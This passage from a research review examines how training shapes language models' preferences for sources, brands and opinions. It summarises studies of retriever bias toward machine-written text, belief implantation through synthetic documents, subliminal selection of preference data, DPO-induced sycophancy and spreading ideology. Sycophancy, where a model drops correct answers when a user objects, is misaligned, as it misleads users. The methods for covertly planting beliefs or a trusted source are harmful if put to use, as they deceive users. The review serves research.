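The language model can't correct for a preference at this stage, because although it can give less weight to a passage in its prompt, it has no access to those the retriever left out. If the prompt has room for five passages, and two with the same content are candidates for fifth place, a slight preference in the encoder determines which one is included. A source swap test on the language model would not detect this preference, because the test starts from passages that the retriever has already picked.

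In retrieval research, "source bias" means ranking text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. The source here is a kind of author rather than a named outlet, and because no label identifies it, the encoder can distinguish it only by the wording. These studies therefore show how fine-tuning can teach a preference for a text's origin through its style, which differs from teaching a model to favour a named outlet.

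Earlier studies had found this bias in finished retrievers, but most of those retrievers had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, asked whether the fine-tuning caused the bias. They compared four encoders that had never trained on relevance labels before and after fine-tuning them on different datasets. They tested the encoders on two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions), which contained both the human-written version of each passage and a version rewritten by the language model Llama 2.

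Let *H* be the percentage of queries for which the top result is a relevant human passage, and *L* the percentage for which it is a relevant machine-written one. The measure of bias is

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H-L}{(H+L)/2}\times 100\%.$$

Xion and Nejdl's printed formula lacks the division by 2, but they used it to calculate their numbers. Positive values indicate a preference for human text, and negative values indicate a preference for machine-written text. After training on MS MARCO, the encoder Contriever had *H* = 24.0 and *L* = 31.0 on SciFact, which gives −7.0/27.5, or −25.5%.

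| Encoder | Test collection | Before | After MS MARCO | After the collection's human text | After the collection's machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever All | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
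| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight scores favoured machine-written text and four favoured human text. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven favoured machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards machine-written text, but that is too strong because three of the scores moved the other way and ended up closer to zero. Some of the scores are also based on very few queries. The two AugTriever encoders found far fewer relevant passages after this training, and the score of −75.9 comes from 9 human and 20 machine-written passages in 300 queries. Contriever is the clearest case because it still worked well after the training and its preference reversed on both collections.

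A larger study supports the general direction of this result. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, fine-tuned three encoders on MS MARCO and tested them on 14 datasets. After fine-tuning, 34 of the 42 scores had moved towards machine-written text and 38 favoured it. Five well-known retrievers that other groups had trained on relevance labels also favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always significantly.

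Other training data had different effects. Fine-tuning on NQ320K's human passages left all four of Xion and Nejdl's encoders with a preference for human text, while SciFact's human passages gave mixed results. With the same questions and content, Contriever scored +96.4 on NQ320K after training on the human-written passages and −49.7 after training on Llama's versions. As machine-written text spreads on the web, retrievers trained on it may rank more of it highly, which Xion and Nejdl warn could create a feedback loop.

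### Why relevance training favours machine-written text

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of MS MARCO as another shortcut. Each step of a retriever's contrastive training presents a query, a relevant passage and some other passages, called negatives, and adjusts the encoder so that the relevant passage scores higher than the negatives. As with DPO, the encoder can do this using any feature that separates relevant passages from negatives, even one unrelated to the query.

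The relevant passages in MS MARCO do differ from the rest in style. They are more fluent, in the sense that a language model finds each next word easier to predict, and they use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two respects. An encoder that has learned to reward this style in relevant passages will also reward it in machine-written ones. Huang and colleagues express the learned score as approximately a sum,

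$$s(q,d) \approx \text{Score}_{\text{meaning}}(q,d) + \text{Score}_{\text{style}}(q,d),$$

so when a human passage and its machine rewrite have the same meaning, the second term decides which ranks higher.

If this account is correct, the bias should be weaker when the negatives differ less in style from the relevant passages. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers with three kinds of negatives and scored the make-up of the top five results from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written).

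- When the negatives were passages relevant to other queries, and so similar in style, the average score was −0.023.
- When they added one negative per query from the general collection, picked for its similarity to the query, it was −0.097.
- When they used only that negative, it was −0.109.

The order is as predicted, but the retriever with the weakest bias was also the worst at finding relevant passages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the negatives also changes how hard the training is. They call relevance training a plausible contributor to the bias, not its only cause.

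It is less clear which features of style matter. In Huang and colleagues' data, fluency correlated only weakly with a passage's score (between −0.021 and −0.033), accounting for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl tested fluency more directly by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever's own encoder and checking whether the more predictable of two matched passages scored higher. On SciFact, it did in 42% of pairs with the original Contriever and 46% with the version trained on MS MARCO, both below the 50% expected by chance.

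Huang and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on naming the features. They computed the average change in a passage's vector from the human-written to the machine-written version, and the average change from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. The two changes pointed in more similar directions than random vectors would. But with vectors of 768 numbers, a cosine similarity of about 0.11 passes their threshold (identical directions would give 1), so the result shows some overlap, though not necessarily a large one.

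Xion and Nejdl leave open why NQ320K had the opposite effect to MS MARCO. One possibility is that the encoder favours wording it saw in training. NQ320K has about 307,000 training questions for only 110,000 passages, so many of the passages an encoder trains on are still in the collection at test time. This explanation would fit the reversal after training on Llama's rewrites, but Xion and Nejdl did not test it.

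### Learning more from some sources than others

A model that prefers a source may also learn more from that source's documents in later training, even if it never has to choose between two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first demonstrated this clearly in 2024, using the made-up aliases and random source strings described earlier. They called the effect implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn without being explicitly trained to.

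The model was Pythia-2.8B, and the data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. A typical statement was "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the source string, or tag, and "xyz" is the alias. In the first stage, the answers to questions about xyz matched Cleopatra if the statement had the reliable tag, and someone else if it had the unreliable one. The second stage had only statements, about new people and aliases, and all of them were true regardless of their tag.

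Even so, the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so it did not reward this difference, and the model learned to reproduce both kinds of statement equally well. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage.

Several controls supported this reading. Aliases that had never appeared in training showed how often the model could be right by guessing, because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers. Other aliases had questions but no statements, and a third group of statements had a tag that was new in the second stage. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and divisions of the data. The effect was small but significant. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion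 parameters and then increased with model size. It vanished when the person's name came before the alias.

In one variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less than perfectly reliable in the first stage. The model ignored tags that were right only half the time. But when the tags were right 95% of the time, it learned *false* statements with the reliable tag better than *true* statements with the unreliable one. Learning was measured by asking the model for the name behind an alias. The source's record outweighed the evidence in the questions and answers, much as the shop's name outweighed some of the product descriptions.

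### The gradient explanation

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. Let $g_S$ be the gradient for a statement and $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step on the statement, with step size η, changes the loss on the question by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_S \cdot g_Q.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, so learning the statement also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the statement without getting better at answering the question. The hypothesis is that the first stage brings the gradients closer together for statements with the reliable tag than for statements with the unreliable one. Later statements with the reliable tag would then have more effect on the model's answers.

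The researchers measured the angle between such gradients before the model had trained on any of the new statements, and found that the gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable tag. The cause of this alignment is less certain. Training on small batches is known to favor solutions where the gradients of different batches agree, so larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect disappeared when each step used practically the whole dataset. But the model also learned less of everything with large batches, so this result doesn't establish the cause.

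Another explanation is that the model stores the tag with each fact and checks it when answering. The researchers used a simple classifier to look for the tag in the model's activations while it answered questions, but could not recover it in the standard format. This makes such a check unlikely, though the model might still retrieve facts from the two kinds of statement differently. The researchers used only toy data, and they describe the lack of a conclusive explanation as the study's main limitation.

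### Documents marked as false

Training on realistic documents has since produced different results. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe false claims, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. After training, the model often used the claim in practical tasks and defended it in a debate.

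Citing the earlier work on tags, researchers tested whether the model would learn less from documents that looked less credible. They rewrote the documents in three ways, making the people and institutions in them all famous, making them all invented, or leaving them out. None of these versions changed how strongly the model believed the documents' claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it changed much more than the documents' apparent credibility.

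Slocum and colleagues then labelled the documents as false. One version began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. Another also explained which parts were false. These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model still learned the claims even though it understood the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it pointed to the notice and recognised them as false.

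The researchers did prevent this by turning the documents into conversations and adding an instruction that the facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. After this training, the model did not believe the claims when the instruction was removed. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only weakened the belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, so its ordinary answers did not change.

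These results limit what one can conclude from the random-tag results but don't contradict them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had seen hundreds of cases in which statements with one tag fitted the answers and statements with the other did not. Slocum and colleagues' warnings declared the documents false, but no other training data showed that documents with such warnings tend to be wrong. Every document also repeated the same claim, whereas each alias in the tag experiments belonged to a different person. It is plausible that a model discounts a source in training only after learning from examples that the source is unreliable, and that a statement saying so is not enough. Testing this would require realistic documents from sources that earlier training examples had shown to be reliable or unreliable.

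Training can make a model much more likely to accept statements that carry a particular marking. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever appears inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The researchers measured a signal of falsity in the models' activations. It was 0.31 to 0.34 for false statements outside the tag and 0.00 to 0.01 for the same statements inside it. The trained models also stood by the tagged falsehoods after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The training also lowered the falsity signal, though much less, for false statements that appeared in the system prompt without the tag.

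## Can training shift preferences for things the data never mentions?

The invented shops and random tags in the earlier experiments appeared throughout the training data, so the models could learn an association. Preference training can also change how much a model favours something its training data almost never mentions. Most of the evidence concerns brands, everyday choices and conversational habits, so its relevance to news outlets and websites is inferred.

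### Naming a brand and recommending one

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from running shoes to search engines. In three versions of the question, the model had to name, choose or recommend a brand, replying with a single name. In a fourth, it first gave an open-ended recommendation, usually a list, and then had to say which brand it would pick.

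| Request | Categories (out of 42) where the most common brand differed from the one models name | Answers that matched the brand the same model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name | – | 89% |
| Choose | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 | 31% |

The models usually named a market leader, but in 26 categories they mostly picked a smaller or more specialised brand. For example, they picked Brooks instead of Nike, Firefox instead of Chrome, and Singapore Airlines instead of Delta. They also tended to agree on the replacement. The most common brand received 76% of the answers when models had to name one, and 60% to 69% in the other three versions.

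The brand a model usually named appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists. When it appeared, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list. The developers' commercial interests don't explain much either. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other labs' models, but Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did.

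Web access may not change these answers. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool for the recommend-then-pick question, and the model answered in all 42 categories without searching.

### Where in training the pick moves

Testing a finished model doesn't show when it acquired this preference, so Parikh used three open training pipelines that release the model after each stage. Each pipeline starts with a base model trained only to predict text, then applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage, Parikh showed the model a list with the brand that models usually name, the brand they usually pick and a third option. Parikh then started the model's reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand came next.

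The percentages below are the probability of choosing the usually picked brand over the usually named one, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ.

| Pipeline | Base model | After SFT | Change at DPO (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 | +16 to +33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 | +6 to +16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 | +7 to +25 |

Reinforcement learning left the percentages about where DPO had put them. The largest change in the table, in OLMo 3 7B, is the least certain. When Parikh had the models write out their picks from longer lists, the share of the usually picked brand rose after DPO from 38% to 49% in Tulu and from 46% to 61% in the larger OLMo, but only from 34% to 36% in OLMo 3 7B. It reached 42% in that model after reinforcement learning.

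The DPO data contained almost no examples that could have taught these picks directly. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs for requests that combined one of the 26 categories with a word such as "recommend" or "best". The usually picked brand came first in three chosen answers and one rejected answer, and the usually named brand came first in five chosen and five rejected answers. Such a search can miss indirect associations. For example, if chosen answers showed more concern for privacy than rejected ones, training might favour the search engine DuckDuckGo without any answer naming it.

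The base models also associated certain brands with advice before DPO. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. DPO may have made the model rely more on the existing association between Firefox and advice, without teaching it anything new about browsers.

The change went beyond brands. In OLMo 3 7B, the probability of choosing pesto when asked for a sauce rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The typical change was much smaller. Across 23 everyday categories, Parikh measured how much asking a model to "choose" rather than "name" something raised the odds of the answer that finished models tend to choose. DPO multiplied this odds ratio by about 1.5 in OLMo 3 7B, 1.2 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 1.1 in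 Tulu.

### Does the judge pass on its taste?

Parikh suspects that the cause is the models used to judge which answers are better. For Tulu, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer to each prompt became the chosen one. If GPT-4o's ratings reflected its preferences, DPO should move Tulu towards the brands GPT-4o prefers.

To test this, Parikh took the categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the Tulu base model's favourite and gave the model from each training stage a list containing both brands. DPO shifted picks towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). The test used the current release of GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated Tulu's data, so its favourites only approximate the earlier version's.

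The shift towards GPT-4o's favourite brand could also be part of the general shift, even if GPT-4o passed on nothing of its own. DPO tended to raise brands that the base model found less obvious, and GPT-4o probably shares many favourites with other finished models. Comparing this shift with the shift towards the favourites of a model that had no part in the rating would help to separate GPT-4o's own influence from the general shift.

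The OLMo models provide no evidence for the idea, but they are a poor test of it. In only half of their preference pairs did the better answer always come from one model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse answer from a much smaller one. The other half drew on about a dozen models. Treating Qwen 3 32B as the teacher, Parikh found shifts of −4 and +3 points towards its brands, neither distinguishable from zero. All three pipelines also come from one lab and share much of their recipe, so other developers' models may have acquired the same preference in another way.

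### How unrelated examples can add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general account of how ordinary preference data could install a specific preference. They describe a behaviour by a system prompt that would produce it, such as an instruction to love owls. Their central hypothesis is that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure,

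$$\log \Pr[r \mid s,p] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r) \rangle,$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *p* the user's prompt and *r* the response. The function φ turns the system prompt into a vector, ψ does the same for the prompt and response together, and the angle brackets are a dot product. Each vector has roughly 10,000 numbers, very few compared with the number of possible texts.

Let $s$ be a system prompt that tells the model to love owls, and let $\varnothing$ be an empty system prompt. The vector $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ represents the effect of the instruction. If the instruction makes a response more probable, that response's vector points slightly in the direction of $v_s$, even if the response is about an unrelated topic such as tax returns.

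For a preference pair with chosen answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, the score is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid s,p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid s,p]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p]} \approx \langle v_s,\ \psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-) \rangle.$$

Suppose the model is twice as likely to give the chosen answer as the rejected one without the owl instruction, and 2.2 times as likely with it. The score is ln 2.2 − ln 2, or about 0.095. A pair like this doesn't mention owls, and training on it alone would hardly affect the model.

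Thousands of such pairs can have a large combined effect because their small common component adds up while their other components largely cancel. For example, if 10,000 difference vectors of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to $v_s$ and otherwise point in random directions, their components along $v_s$ add up to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The length of the summed random parts grows only with the square root of the number of vectors, to about 100. The total has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to $v_s$, so training on all the pairs pushes the model mostly towards loving owls. Real training pairs have other things in common, such as helpfulness, so training on them would also push the model in those directions.

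Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, set out two further assumptions that the account needs. The first is that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, and barely changes ψ. The second is that different models have approximately the same ψ, so pairs selected with one model should also work on another. The formal guarantee is only that the trained model's changes correlate with those the system prompt would cause, not that the model acquires the full behaviour.

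In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes an experiment on how often models mention a particular animal. The team scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, using a system prompt about loving that animal. They removed every example that mentioned the animal, kept the top-scoring tenth and fine-tuned models on those examples. With no system prompt, they counted mentions of the animal in 100 answers to each of ten general questions. One fine-tuned model, asked for budgeting advice, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.

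Other researchers have also used the method successfully. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs to encourage either flattery of the user or malicious behaviour. DPO on these pairs increased the intended trait more than DPO on a random subset, including in models unrelated to the one that had scored the pairs.

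In all these experiments, someone selected the data to produce the effect, whereas OLMo's and Tulu's DPO data weren't selected to promote pesto. A judge model could accidentally produce a similar effect if it rated answers that matched its preferences slightly higher across many subjects. The log-linear account makes this plausible, but Parikh's results don't show that it happened.

### Sycophancy from neutral answers

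The best evidence that the choice of models used to produce the data can have an unintended effect comes from research on sycophantic agreement, which means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured it on 1,000 factual questions that all the tested models had answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert or a textbook disagreed. OLMo 3 7B changed 12% of its answers to wrong ones before DPO and 32% after it.

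Nothing obvious in the DPO data accounts for this. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact. The chosen answers endorsed the user's position no more often than the rejected answers did (about 5.9% versus 6.4%).

The difference between the two models that wrote the answers explains more. For half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. DPO can separate the two sets by learning anything the first model does more than the second. The reward that best explains such labels is

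$$\log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer *y*. Qwen3-32B writes better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so a student that learns to resemble the first and not the second may pick up both traits.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% after training on this half of the data with the original labels, and 0.6% with the labels swapped. They also trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

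No small group of examples was responsible for the behaviour. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to it did not reduce it. Selecting 25,000 pairs with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with a random selection, although the same method worked on Tulu 2.5. If all the pairs contrast the same two models, a random sample may contain most of the signal.

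DPO does not always have this effect. In the official Tulu 3 models, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage, which also shifted Tulu's brand choices. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tulu's answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two model families, so larger models may behave differently.

Of these results, this one is the most closely related to how models weigh sources. A user who objects is a source whose claim conflicts with the model's own knowledge, and some of the objections cited experts, textbooks or research. DPO made the models give such objections more weight, but this doesn't show how they would choose between two newspapers.

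### Raters from four countries

Human raters might pass on their views in the same way as judge models. A small experiment at Stanford looked for this by fine-tuning four copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one each on the preferences of raters from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 DPO pairs drawn from neutral conversations. The experimenters had three hypotheses:

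- **The models would differ in style.** This held, but weakly. Comparing the American and British models on 22 features of their writing, the experimenters found reliable differences in three. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks.
- **Each model would move towards the opinions of its raters' country.** This did not hold. On 2,556 questions from international surveys, no model showed a reliable advantage for its own country.
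- **A classifier could tell from the style which raters had trained a model.** This did not hold in any useful sense. The classifier was right 52.7% of the time, give or take 9.6 points, when guessing would give 50%.

Even the support for the first hypothesis is shaky. With 22 features and 95% intervals, about one would appear different by chance. Two training runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the raters.

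The lack of an effect on opinions does not contradict the other studies, because this experiment was much smaller. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the sycophancy of the official OLMo model. The differences between two groups of people rating everyday conversations may also be much less systematic than those between a large model and a tiny one. Still, the experiment shows that training on neutral preference data does not always pass on the raters' opinions to a noticeable degree.

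### The goblins

A preference can also spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it, as happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

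Training applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions of the creatures rose in answers to prompts with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts without them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, some of those answers become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

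The evidence for the original reward is good, since the reward favoured the words that spread. OpenAI is more careful about the spread, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins would disappear. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits the feedback loop but doesn't show how much of the increase the loop caused.

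The goblin case shows how a preference trained in one setting can reach others. It is not a case of hidden transmission, because goblins did appear in OpenAI's training examples, whereas OLMo's DPO data contained almost no brand recommendations. The word "goblin" was unusual enough for users and employees to notice. A model that recommended one newspaper slightly more often after each release would attract much less attention.

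### What this could mean for publishers and websites

Preference training may make a model favor a publisher more or less even if the data never names that publisher. This is an inference from studies of brands, sauces and sycophancy, none of which measured source preferences before and after DPO. Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same Llama base preferred markedly different sources after different later training. This is consistent with the inference, but the comparison doesn't isolate DPO from the rest of the training.

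A preference for certain brands would not translate directly into a preference for sources. The models that Parikh tested named Walmart as a supermarket but picked Aldi, while all 12 of Song and colleagues' shopping agents favoured Walmart's listings. Parikh's models picked Reddit as a social network, yet most of the shopping agents avoided it. A model can apparently favour a site for one purpose and avoid it for another, so a publisher could not use how often chatbots recommend it by name to estimate its chances of being cited.

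If judge models pass on their preferences to the models they help train, a publisher would have little direct influence over whether those models prefer it. More mentions in the training text might make a model more likely to name the publisher but no more likely to recommend it. Developers who use the same judge could also end up with models that prefer similar sources, though shared web text would explain that too.

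Someone could try to create the effect on purpose by using Aden-Ali and colleagues' method with a system prompt that expresses trust in a particular news site instead of love for an animal. The selected data would not need to mention the site. It is unknown whether this would change which reports a model believes.

Researchers could test this directly with the public OLMo and Tulu models. They could run a source swap test on the models before and after DPO, then repeat the training with the chosen and rejected answers reversed, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. If DPO shifted the preference for an outlet and reversing the labels shifted it the other way, the contrast between the answers would be the cause, even if none of them named the outlet.

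## Does a narrow preference spread to unrelated judgements?

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to trust a particular source and then tested its judgements on unrelated subjects. Song et al. and Schuster et al. tested only further choices between sources. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of AI users and tested cooperation and trust in people's motives, but not trust in sources of information. Most of the evidence on spread therefore comes from models trained on opinions, tastes or loyalties, and applying it to sources is an inference.

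### Deference to users and to other sources

The closest evidence on sources comes from an experiment that disabled some of a model's weights instead of fine-tuning them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked whether models defer to a user's mistaken claims through a separate mechanism or because they generally tend to accept claims in the prompt.

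They collected 512 cases for each of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in which the model had abandoned a correct answer because the user doubted it or suggested another. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on these deferential answers, using

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

A high score means the deferential answers depend on that weight. The researchers excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million, to zero.

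Both models then deferred to users less often, even on new questions and with new wording, and performed about as well as before on reading, knowledge and programming tests. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, whether the source was right or wrong, although the examples used to choose the weights mentioned no such sources. When the researchers chose weights using claims from reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples of deference produced 70–85% of the same weights, so the mechanisms for deferring to users and for relying on reliable sources are related but not identical.

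A change in how much weight a model gives one source can therefore affect how much weight it gives others. But the experiment made the models less responsive to claims in general, which is different from making them prefer one newspaper to another. It also had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's work.

Models also associate attitudes to sources with politics. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), six models were given a memory note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media. The first citations in their answers shifted to the political right by about as much as when the note identified the user as a Republican. Citations of misinformation and conspiracy articles rose by 6.3 percentage points, and Claude models accounted for the increase. The models may only have been catering to this user. Fine-tuning might act on the same association,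 but the experiment involved no training and so did not test this.

### Training on economics and music

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, provide the most detailed evidence that a narrow opinion can spread. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, going through each set four times. The main datasets were:

- 200 questions about economics, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers.
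- 100 questions about musical taste, with answers that favoured either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop, and another 150 with answers that were either snobbish about classical music or open to every genre.
- 100 questions about food safety, with accurate answers, accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, or pseudoscientific answers.
- 50 to 62 questions on each of three commercial subjects: business and finance, workplace policy, and food supplements.

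Claude Opus 4 wrote all versions of each answer in a single request, so that they would differ only in stance or tone. The instructions for the economics answers ruled out mentioning parties or politicians and using partisan vocabulary. For a question about the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer was that taxing capital discourages investment, and the left-leaning answer was to tax capital income and wealth. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

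To measure spread, Graham and colleagues asked the models about subjects that the training had not covered. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, placed each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt *p* and a dimension *k*, such as social values, the shift is

$$\Delta_k(p) = S_k^{\text{tuned}}(p) - S_k^{\text{original}}(p),$$

where the two terms are the average scores of the fine-tuned model and the original model over repeated answers. Averaging over a category's prompts gives $\bar{\Delta}_k$. Graham and colleagues define "breadth" as the range of categories in which this average differs significantly from zero.

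Their other measure, "amplification", compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which the original model sees five of the training examples in its prompt. The amplification is the gap between the average shifts of the fine-tuned model and the prompted model,

$$\bar{\Delta}_k^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{\Delta}_k^{\text{prompted}}.$$

Suppose the original model averages 0.60 on questions about crime, the prompted model 0.55 and the fine-tuned model 0.40. Prompting with the examples changed the average by −0.05 and fine-tuning changed it by −0.20, so the amplification is −0.15, or 0.15 towards the right.

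The economics training shifted answers in the expected direction in most categories, including criminal justice and the environment. It also changed answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food. Answers to questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The next table shows the average shift outside the subject of the training.

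| Training data | Average shift (negative is towards the right) |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance | +0.131 |
| Workplace policy | +0.152 |

The business answers covered practical matters such as pricing and investment portfolios, yet had about three-quarters of the effect of the economics answers. Fifty answers about workplace policy had nearly as much effect as 200 left-leaning answers about economics. The workplace answers are less neutral than their subject suggests, though, and many readers would recognise the political outlook behind them. One advises against ordering staff back to the office because this burdens carers and disabled employees, and another treats women's higher rate of leaving as proof of a systemic problem.

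Training on country music or hip-hop produced a similar split between right and left. The model trained on classical music answers shifted less consistently, and it moved left on the environment. Rewriting the answers in a chatbot's usual tone weakened the effect for both economics and music.

The economics training also affected choices between literal directions. Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right-coded" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning answers chose it 54–55% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning answers 39–42%. Choices between east and west did not change. The researchers suspect that a shallow association between words caused the shift, so this result is weak evidence about the models' political views.

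### How well does the result hold up?

The judge could have caused the apparent shifts, so Graham and colleagues had three other models, two of them from other developers, score the same answers. The shifts in their scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those in the original judge's scores. Multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. On a separate test based on US opinion surveys, the partisan score moved slightly in the expected directions, from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

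The fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original model on a set of school mathematics problems, except after pseudoscientific training. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results. Mixing generic examples into the training data weakened the shifts but did not eliminate them.

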